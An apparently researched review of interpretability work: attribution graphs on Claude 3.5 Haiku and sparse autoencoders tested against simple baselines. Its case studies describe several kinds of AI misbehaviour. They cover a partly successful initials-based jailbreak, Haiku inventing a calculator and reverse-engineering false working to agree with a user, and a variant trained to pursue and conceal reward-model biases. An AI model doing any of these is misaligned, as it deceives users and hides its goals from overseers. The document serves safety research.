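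The team therefore built a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model. It runs the original model on the prompt and makes two changes to the replacement:

1. At every layer and token, it adds the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. In the graph, each of these corrections appears as an error node.
2. It freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep their size under control.

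The corrected model's output on that prompt matches the original exactly only because the corrections guarantee it. An error node influences other nodes but receives no input, so the graph doesn't explain what produced the error. The match also doesn't show that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

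Freezing attention also limits what a graph can explain. The graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this answer, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt".

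### Calculating the edges

With attention frozen and the neurons replaced, the only nonlinearity left is each latent's own threshold. The edge from latent s to latent t is

(value of s) × Σ (decoder direction of s at layer l · J · encoder direction of t)

The sum runs from the layer where s reads to the layer just before the one where t reads. J represents how the frozen attention layers and the residual stream transform the signal along the way. The edges into t add up to t's value before the threshold is applied.

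In an invented example, t reads at layer 8 and has a threshold of 1:

| Source | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Latent p, layer 5 | 2.0 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Latent q, layer 6 | 1.5 × (0.1 − 0.3) | −0.3 |
| A token of the prompt | | 0.5 |
| An error node | | 0.6 |

The total is 2.0, so t is active with that value. Without p the total would be 0.8, and t would be inactive. The researchers can also see that a fair part of t's input is unexplained because it comes from an error node.

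Calculating all the edges into one node takes one backward pass through the original model, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of active latents. At Haiku's average of 235 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To save compute, the team sometimes works backwards from the output, calculating edges for the most influential latents first.

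### Pruning

Nobody can read a graph with millions of edges, so a program removes the parts that matter least to the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the invented example the absolute values add up to 2.6, so p supplies 1.2 / 2.6, or 46%, of t's input. If t in turn supplies half of the output's input, p has an influence of 0.23 on the output through t. The program adds up such products over every path, of any length. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total is

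B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a prompt in which the research model has to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, with removed nodes counted as errors.

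| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers chose the default by hand and call it arbitrary. Their graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

They also used these measures to check whether the CLT was worth its compute. On one prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the graph from single-layer transcoders. On another, the CLT's completeness was about the same (0.80 against 0.78), but it did better on a stricter score, the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens (0.61 against 0.37). On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT collapsed the chain of seven into latents in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but the single-layer graph shows Copenhagen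 and Denmark latents reinforcing each other. If the model works that way too, the CLT's simpler account is wrong.

### Supernodes

In the last simplification step, researchers manually group latents with the same role into supernodes. For example, the research model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the start of a made-up name, with "DAG". Three latents respond to "Digital", each to a different capitalization or context. The researchers treat them as one because only the initial D matters for this prompt and all three influence the same later latents. The final diagram has groups for the words, groups that promote a letter in the right position, and a group that promotes "DAG".

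Researchers have to group latents partly because the latents are narrower than the concepts they care about. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew.

Grouping is also subjective. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode included a latent that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The researchers tried grouping latents automatically, for example by the similarity of their decoder directions, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their final diagrams explain, because they deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts such as "this is a math problem". Readers therefore have to judge the groups by inspecting the latents in them.

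### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test a graph, the researchers change a supernode in Haiku and check whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. In their case studies, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups of latents before measuring these effects.

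Changing a latent that writes to many layers by adding its direction at each one could count the same effect twice, because its effect on layer 3, for example, may partly result from its effect on layer 2. The researchers instead calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model run normally from the end of that range. They keep attention patterns frozen here too.

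This procedure makes some predictions almost certain to come true. If latent A feeds latent B directly, suppressing A will weaken B, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed connection. Testing the later effects is more informative. If B feeds C, and C promotes a certain word, researchers can check whether suppressing A also weakens C and makes the word less likely.

In the acronym example, the researchers reversed the sign of every latent in a supernode. Suppressing "Digital" weakened the latents that promote "D", and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened those that promote "DA". Suppressing the single latent for the letter A had only a minor effect on the answer until they increased the strength to five times its normal value. They also tried several layer ranges for each supernode and reported the one with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm the direction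 of an effect but are less useful for confirming its size.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers removed every latent in each prompt's graph, one at a time, and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation averaged 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs capture many real connections. Agreement was worse for effects many layers later, because discrepancies between the local replacement model and the original accumulate with each layer.

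### Reading a graph by hand

Researchers study the graphs in an interactive browser that shows the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top, with a node for each latent at each token. Clicking a node shows the text that activates the latent, the tokens it promotes, and its connections. Users can trace a path, label latents and group them into supernodes. Anthropic released a simplified version as open source. Ameisen told Latent Space that the browser took much more work than the diagrams in the papers because the team does all of its analysis there.

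Even with these tools, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes "a few hours of human effort" to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Ameisen's figure for going from a prompt to an explanation is minutes, but he may have meant the time to produce a graph and get a first idea of it, whereas the hours include careful reading. Neither figure comes from a published measurement. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a useful result takes more labour than a single graph.

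Each graph explains only one output token, which limits the method more than prompt length does. Ameisen said that if a reasoning model writes 6,000 tokens before it answers, reading 6,000 graphs is not feasible. At three hours per graph, one person would need 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. He suggested comparing one series of outputs with another instead of examining tokens one at a time.

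Automation could reduce the labour. Ameisen said that labelling latents and grouping them were the most manual steps, and that neither was too hard for Claude. But according to their paper, his team generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could chart a latent's response to every possible sum, and these charts exposed errors in human labels based on sample texts alone. They had taken one latent to represent sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for vaguer subjects, such as refusals, cannot be checked this way.

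Another way to avoid reading a graph for every prompt would be to study the connections that are the same for all prompts. For two latents in a CLT, the fixed part is the dot product between the later latent's encoder direction and the sum of the earlier latent's decoder directions for the layers in between. Most of these weights were hard to interpret because millions of latents share one residual stream, so many pairs have a large weight but never activate together. In a sample from the research model, a significant share of even the largest positive weights connected latents that never activated together on about 150 million tokens.

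Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by weighting each connection by how often its two latents were active together. This works badly for inhibition, because a latent that always suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time. The researchers did better when they considered only latents that were active on addition problems, and most of the connections among those latents made sense. But they had to choose the subject in advance, and few subjects are as easy to define as addition.

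## March 2025: what the Haiku graphs found and how far they hold

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues apply attribution graphs to ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku and check the graphs by changing latents in Haiku itself.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at a probability of 98%. It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence and never represent Texas at all. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which of these happened in an earlier example about Kobe Bryant and California.

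Haiku's graph contains two routes from Dallas to the latents that promote "Austin", one through Texas and a shortcut that skips it. On the first route, latents for Dallas, and to a lesser extent latents for the word "state", activate latents for Texas. Latents for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capital cities. This group and the Texas group both make "Austin" more likely, partly by acting on the output directly and partly through the latents that promote that word.

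If the graph is right, suppressing the Dallas latents should weaken the Texas latents but not the capital-city group, so Haiku should name the wrong capital. The researchers set the Dallas latents to minus two times their normal value. The Texas latents weakened, the capital-city group hardly changed, and Haiku's two most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When the researchers suppressed the capital-city group instead, Haiku stopped naming capitals.

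They then replaced the Texas latents with latents taken from similar prompts about other places.

| Latents put in place of Texas | Multiple of their normal activation | Haiku's likeliest answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

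A memorized link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain these answers, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Haiku evidently looks up the capital of whichever place the latents represent. The intervention had to be four times as strong for places that are not US states, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the latents for these places fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states.

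### Choosing the rhyme first

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A language model produces one token at a time, so they expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

In the graph for "rabbit", latents for rhymes with "it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. These latents later promoted "rabbit" as the final word. If the graph is right, changing the latents at the line break will change the ending, and perhaps the words leading up to it.

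When the second line is written up to "starving", Haiku normally gives "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, "habit" rose to 95%. They also suppressed the latents for both words, injected a "green" latent from another poem, and had Haiku rewrite the whole line. About 73% of the new lines ended in "green". Another graph showed that the "rabbit" latents also promoted the word "like", which leads into a comparison. Without those latents, Haiku's line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

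The best evidence for planning is that the intervention changed the final word only when the researchers applied it at the line break. Haiku's plan was loose, though, since without any intervention only 22% of its sampled lines ended in "rabbit", while 34% ended in "habit" and 34% in "it".

In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" produced the chosen ending 70% of the time. One of the published examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses. The forced endings in those examples don't rhyme with the first line. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their dictionary lacks latents for some words.

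### When Haiku's explanation doesn't match its computation

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using latents for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. The other works out the last digit, using a latent that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do it by a separate process.

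The latent for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which Haiku has to predict the year. The correct year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this latent with one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the latent represents a step in a calculation and not just a kind of text.

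A second mismatch involves chain of thought, the working a model writes out before its answer. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, which it cannot do in its head. Without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and its graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the user claimed to have worked out the answer as 4, Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Its graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

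Suppressing the latents for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. The researchers also ran a test without using latents, by changing the answer that the user claimed. When the user claimed 1, 2 or 3, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 respectively and agreed with the user. The claim of 3 therefore led Haiku to the correct answer through false working. In a control problem that Haiku could solve, with the square root of 0.64 in place of the cosine, its final answer was 4, which was correct, whatever the user claimed.

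The graph does not show why Haiku used the hint. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, so the case is weak evidence of how well graphs would expose false reasoning that nobody suspects.

### Names that Haiku knows

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologizes and says it can find no record of him. In the graph, "can't answer" latents are active by default when Haiku replies to a user, and latents for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" latents suppress both groups, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

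The researchers therefore predicted that activating the "known answer" latents in the Batkin prompt would make Haiku invent a sport. With the latents at five times their normal strength, the probability that Haiku would begin a refusal fell from 99.7% to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely answer at 51%. With the same latents at 15 times normal strength, Haiku credited Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, with a work called "The Batson Principle".

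An error that Haiku made without intervention fits this account. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku chose a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" latents were weakly active, presumably because Haiku recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these latents strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

Activating the "unfamiliar name" latents in the Jordan prompt was predicted to make Haiku refuse, but it still answered "Basketball" even with those latents at 20 times their normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues write that such failures were uncommon in their case studies. They infer that the latents and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism.

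### Refusing a request, and failing to

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or ammonia but refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. In the graph, latents for this danger activate a group of latents for harmful requests, which leads to the refusal. When the researchers suppressed the danger latents, Haiku wrote the advertisement but added a warning later. When they suppressed the harmful-request group, it wrote something closer to a public safety notice.

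Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal latents. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to a general concept of a harmful request.

Anthropic also studied a jailbreak that partly worked. The user gave Haiku a phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and began to comply, then refused after one sentence. The graph shows separate latents promoting each letter, and none that combine them into the idea of a bomb before Haiku writes the word. After it wrote the word, latents for bombs and for a how-to question were both active, but Haiku apparently had not connected them into a request for bomb-making instructions.

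To test this, the researchers activated a "make a bomb" latent right after Haiku wrote the word, which could make it refuse immediately. Activating latents for bombs in general did not make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength they tried, and raised its probability to 6% at most.

The refusal exposed a gap in the method. In the graph, latents for the start of a new sentence helped to trigger the refusal. When the researchers set these latents to zero with the attention patterns frozen, Haiku still refused, but more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku continued with the instructions. A large part of the mechanism must therefore work through attention, which the graph leaves out.

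### A version of Haiku with a hidden goal

The last case study used a variant of Haiku that Sam Marks and colleagues had trained to have a secret goal. They had fine-tuned it on invented documents about an Oxford study of odd biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues then trained the variant to satisfy some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. It also began to satisfy biases that appeared only in the documents.

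Lindsey and colleagues trained a new cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on this variant and found a latent that represents the biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant. Without that format, it was active on only one of them, which asked for a poem. The variant seems to have attached the biases to its role as an assistant, whatever the topic.

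Suppressing this latent and related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the variant usually added advice to call 911 or to vote. Suppression cut the share of answers advising people to call 911 from 42% to 6%, and the share advising them to vote from 56% to zero. The bias latents had only a small role in the graph for a third habit, recommending chocolate in recipes, because the variant had also learned a direct path from cooking to chocolate.

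These results show that a hidden goal can be visible in a model's internals even when the model has learned not to mention it. But the researchers knew the goal before they started, and specific training documents described it. They list subtler goals as an open question.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that about three quarters of the prompts gave no satisfying insight, and they list the usual reasons. Many answers do not depend on a single crucial token, and the team had not extended the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Obscure names and disguised language fill a graph with error nodes because the dictionary has few latents for them. Graphs are also poor at explaining why a model did not do something, because they leave out inactive latents.

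The graphs don't fully explain attention, which limits them on ordinary questions as well as jailbreaks. In a multiple-choice question, they can miss how Haiku decided which option was right. In graphs of prompts asking for the opposite of "small", the connection between "opposite" and "large" seems to run through attention, so the researchers had to draw it as a dotted line. They hoped future work on attributing attention would fill the gap.

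The researchers chose simple prompts partly to avoid large reconstruction errors, but the published graphs still contain significant contributions from error nodes. They describe the cases as existence proofs and "a biased sample", and do not claim that the mechanisms are common in Haiku or in other models.

### Is the mechanism Haiku's own?

The training method for cross-layer transcoders may encourage the replacement model to compute Haiku's answer differently than Haiku does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model with a known computation. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, and common sparsity penalties rewarded this.

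For example, suppose a model's first layer checks whether A and B are both present, and its second layer uses the result to check whether C is present as well. When all three are present, a faithful dictionary needs two active latents, one in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single latent in the first layer that detects all three and writes the outputs of both layers. The penalty is lower with one active latent, but the graph then shows the model's two steps as one.

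Because of this bias, a step's absence from a graph is weaker evidence than its presence. The Texas step appeared in the Dallas graph despite the bias toward leaving steps out, and the replacement experiments support it. A graph with only a direct link from Dallas to Austin would have been poor evidence that Haiku skips Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues' main check on this problem is to intervene on Haiku itself. The procedure guarantees some of the effects on other latents but not changes in Haiku's output, so they give the output changes the most weight.

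The strength of the interventions is another reason for doubt. The rhyme experiments set latents to minus ten times their normal level, and Lindsey and colleagues needed about four times the normal activation to make Haiku give synonyms instead of opposites. They acknowledge that this suggests the graphs miss part of the mechanism. An intervention that strong might also change an answer for reasons unrelated to a latent's meaning, but two of their results count against this. The intervention in the poem worked only at the line break, and general bomb latents could not do what the "make a bomb" latent did.

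Selection bias is harder to rule out. The researchers write that they tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing each case. Like fixing the labels in advance, this makes it less likely that they picked cases because the experiments succeeded. But they chose cases in which the graph made sense, so their results cannot show how often a new graph would be right.

Anthropic's researchers argue that the best test of a method is what it discovers, as with a microscope. The poem is a good example because the graph contradicted their expectations. They did not formally record those expectations in advance or run a blinded comparison, so the claim that the graphs surprised them is subjective. The poem result is a good reason to develop the method further, but anyone making a safety decision needs to know how often the method fails.

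Lindsey and colleagues make the same distinction. An intervention can support a graph's account of one prompt, but they write that if the method found no problem in a model, this would be only "a very modest update" towards thinking the model safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed something.

### Tests on other models

Outsiders could repeat the test with the user's claimed answer, which only needs prompts, but they cannot build graphs for Haiku because its weights are private. Replications have therefore used other models. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, EleutherAI and Goodfire, an interpretability company that also published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. Such work can show whether the method carries over to other models, but not whether Haiku works as its graphs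 suggest.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports results for GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The replacement score, the share of influence from prompt to answer that passes through latents instead of error nodes, was about 0.8 on both. A GPT-2 graph for a prompt asking for the opposite of "large" scored 0.77. These graphs leave about a fifth of the influence unexplained, even in models far smaller than commercial ones. The score also cannot show whether a transcoder has combined two steps into one.

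Replacing a model's layers without correcting the resulting errors is a harsher test. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies it to an image classifier. Accuracy stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. For language models, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still cites the 50% match that Ameisen and colleagues reported for their research model.

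The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation. The study of unfaithful circuits found preliminary evidence that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produce sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. When the circuits differ this much, at least one of the graphs is misleading, and only experiments on the original model can show which.

Those experiments are more convincing with a control for the strength of the intervention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes one in which the researchers also steer a random set of latents from outside the labelled groups, with as many in each layer as the labelled set has. If the random set changes the answer as often as the labelled set does, the labels don't explain the effect.

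## March to December 2025: sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Before 2025, the laboratories mostly judged their dictionaries by comparing latents with neurons, or one SAE design with another. Such comparisons don't show whether a dictionary is worth the compute and storage it takes. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better.

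### Detecting harmful requests

One of these tests came from the Google DeepMind team that had released *Gemma Scope*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported it in March 2025 in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help researchers catch a deceptive model, they should already help with some easier task, and they chose detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful.

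The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The team expected the probe to do better than the SAE on prompts like those it had trained on, because probes are trained with labels and SAEs are not. They expected the SAE to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with thousands of weights can learn accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier built on a few latents, each standing for a concept such as danger or violence, should be less likely to learn such patterns.

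The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, with ordinary ones from Alpaca, a set of instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned some harmful texts into harmless prompts by changing the task, for example by asking only for a word count. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

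The team scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. All the classifiers took their input from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Could not fit even the training data | Below the probe |
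| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly below the probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the first probe | About 0.05 below the first probe |

The last row suggests that part of the problem is in the reconstruction, which keeps almost everything a probe needs for familiar prompts but loses more of what it needs for new ones. Choosing better latents would probably not have closed the whole gap.

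The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on real conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues could not tell what caused the rest. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts inside Gemma, or the SAE may have missed the relevant concepts. Latents for accidental patterns may also be as easy to find as latents for the real signal. The team was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

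The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless set contained questions. They then cleaned the data, which removed a shortcut that the linear probe would presumably have learned too. The comparison therefore slightly understates how useful the SAEs were, although Smith and colleagues thought simpler methods could have found the same flaw.

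### What the team decided

In the post's summary, the team wrote that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It kept SAEs as a tool and planned to do other interpretability research by comparing the internals of different models and studying models trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. The team's list of posts, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, includes one recruiting people for applied interpretability.

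Some critics reported a broader decision than the team had described. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) opens by stating that Google DeepMind was deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability. It later connects the decision to SAEs, which is closer to what the team wrote. The opening sentence would have been more accurate in December, when the team turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks.

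The team based its decision on the harmful-intent test and on other groups' poor results with SAEs in steering, probing, and making models forget dangerous knowledge. It also thought that the few successes involved rather contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that is probably easy for an SAE to represent.

### Steering with a prompt instead

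The steering result came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford paper that compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several simple ways of finding a direction in a model's activations. It used descriptions of 500 *Gemma Scope* latents at each of four sites across the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to test how well each method could detect the described concept or make Gemma write about it.

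For the methods that need labelled data, a commercial language model wrote responses containing the concept, and Gemma's ordinary responses served as counterexamples. Each concept had 144 examples in total. The detection test added harder counterexamples that used a related word in another sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, this could be a text about bridge, the card game.

In the steering test, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction, and was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A steered model that wrote fluently about the bridge but ignored the question would be rated 2, 0 and 2, for a final score of 0 instead of the ordinary average of 1.33.

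Prompting steered Gemma best, followed by fine-tuning. The best detector was the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. SAEs were not competitive at either steering or detection. Templeton and colleagues had tried the same subtraction on Claude 3 Sonnet with only one or two examples of each concept. Wu and colleagues used 72 examples with the concept and 72 without, at less than $0.00006 per example, or less than a cent per concept.

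Two features of *AxBench*'s design make the result less damaging to SAEs. The researchers selected latents by their automatic descriptions, so an inaccurate description would make a useful latent score poorly. The SAEs also supplied the list of concepts. A researcher who has the list can easily find a direction for each concept, but the benchmark scores don't count the SAEs' role in supplying it.

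Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed the first point. When they used supervision to choose and relabel latents, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning. They call this a "partial rebuttal". It is partial because prompting had beaten fine-tuning in the original benchmark, and because supervision gives up some of the SAE's advantage of needing no labels. They also found that the part of their pipeline based only on interpretability chose latents whose effects matched their labels surprisingly well.

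### Probes on latents, and models that have learned nothing

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes in conditions that should favour them, such as scarce examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar data. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets. Because this is useful only if one can predict when it will happen, the researchers also compared toolkits with and without SAE probes. They found no way of combining methods in which adding SAE probes consistently helped.

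*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising early results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. For example, a single SAE latent could expose wrong labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but simple methods without an SAE could also find such errors.

An Anthropic study of prompts about biological misuse had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the prompt. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni's group showed that SAE probes do not consistently keep this advantage over probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

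Other researchers questioned whether the usual scores measure anything a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and automated interpretation gave the latents scores similar to those from trained transformers. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2023 with a small model whose weights they had shuffled. When a random network reads real text, its activations still depend on the tokens, so an SAE can find latents that are easy to describe.

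The study was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The researchers later renamed it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which presents the result as a flaw in the metrics. That seems right, because the result does not show that latents from a trained model are meaningless.

The average score also hides how often unreadable latents are active, a problem Callum McDougall described in the DeepMind post. Suppose 9,900 of an SAE's 10,000 latents each respond to one pair of neighbouring tokens and score 1, while the other 100 are unreadable and score 0. The average is 0.99. But if those 100 latents account for 80% of all activations, a researcher who looks at the latents active on a typical text will mostly see unreadable ones. McDougall recommended weighting each latent by how often it is active,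 which lowers the score in this hypothetical example to 0.2.

Reconstruction error can mislead in a similar way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. This can happen because many dictionaries can rebuild the same data. For example, an SAE with directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can rebuild any positive mixture of two features that point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), though none of its latents matches either feature. The sparsity penalty is supposed to rule out such solutions. The percentages may not apply to Gemma or Claude, because real activations may differ from artificial ones.

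### Finding concepts nobody asked for

The main defence of SAEs is that these tests all start from a concept somebody has already named. A supervised method has an advantage when it has clean labelled examples, but an SAE might still show researchers something they did not know to look for.

Sam Marks of Anthropic made a related objection in the comments on the DeepMind post, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that generalizes better than a linear probe. In his view, the harmful-intent test showed only that classifiers restricted to a few concepts don't necessarily generalize better. He also said that a linear probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method, because nobody interprets its direction, so a win for the probe would count against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular.

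One of the post's authors replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Another commenter pointed out that Gemma's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the datasets, so an SAE could represent Gemma's concept correctly and still perform worse. The commenter suggested using latents to predict Gemma's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether an SAE captures the model's own concepts, though a company that wants to block harmful requests still needs a detector for its own definition of harm.

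There is some good evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery. Two trainees supervised by the DeepMind team were using SAEs to study hallucination when they found latents that distinguish names a model knows facts about from names it doesn't. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts or decline easy questions. But it is hard to say what the trainees would have found without an SAE. Another member of the DeepMind team wrote in the thread that SAEs may still be useful for generating hypotheses, but it was unclear whether they do this better than methods with no large upfront cost.

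Marks himself attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He had higher hopes for cases in which researchers know about a problem but have no data that isolates it. In one of his experiments, a classifier guessed people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. Marks and his colleagues made it ignore gender by removing latents, without using any examples that separated the two. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, which made the task look easier than he had thought. He still considered the argument sound for harder cases.

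### Amodei against Hendrycks and Hiscott

In April 2025, a month after the DeepMind post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for much more investment in interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he described a race between understanding AI and making it more powerful. He wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems while ignorant of how they work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

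Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warned that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it. He cited as evidence the work on circuits in Claude and an exercise in which teams had to find a flaw that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

This evidence falls far short of the 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems. Meeting that goal would require researchers to know how often their methods miss a problem, and Lindsey and colleagues could not give that rate for attribution graphs. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but about two thirds of the latents in the dictionary were dead.

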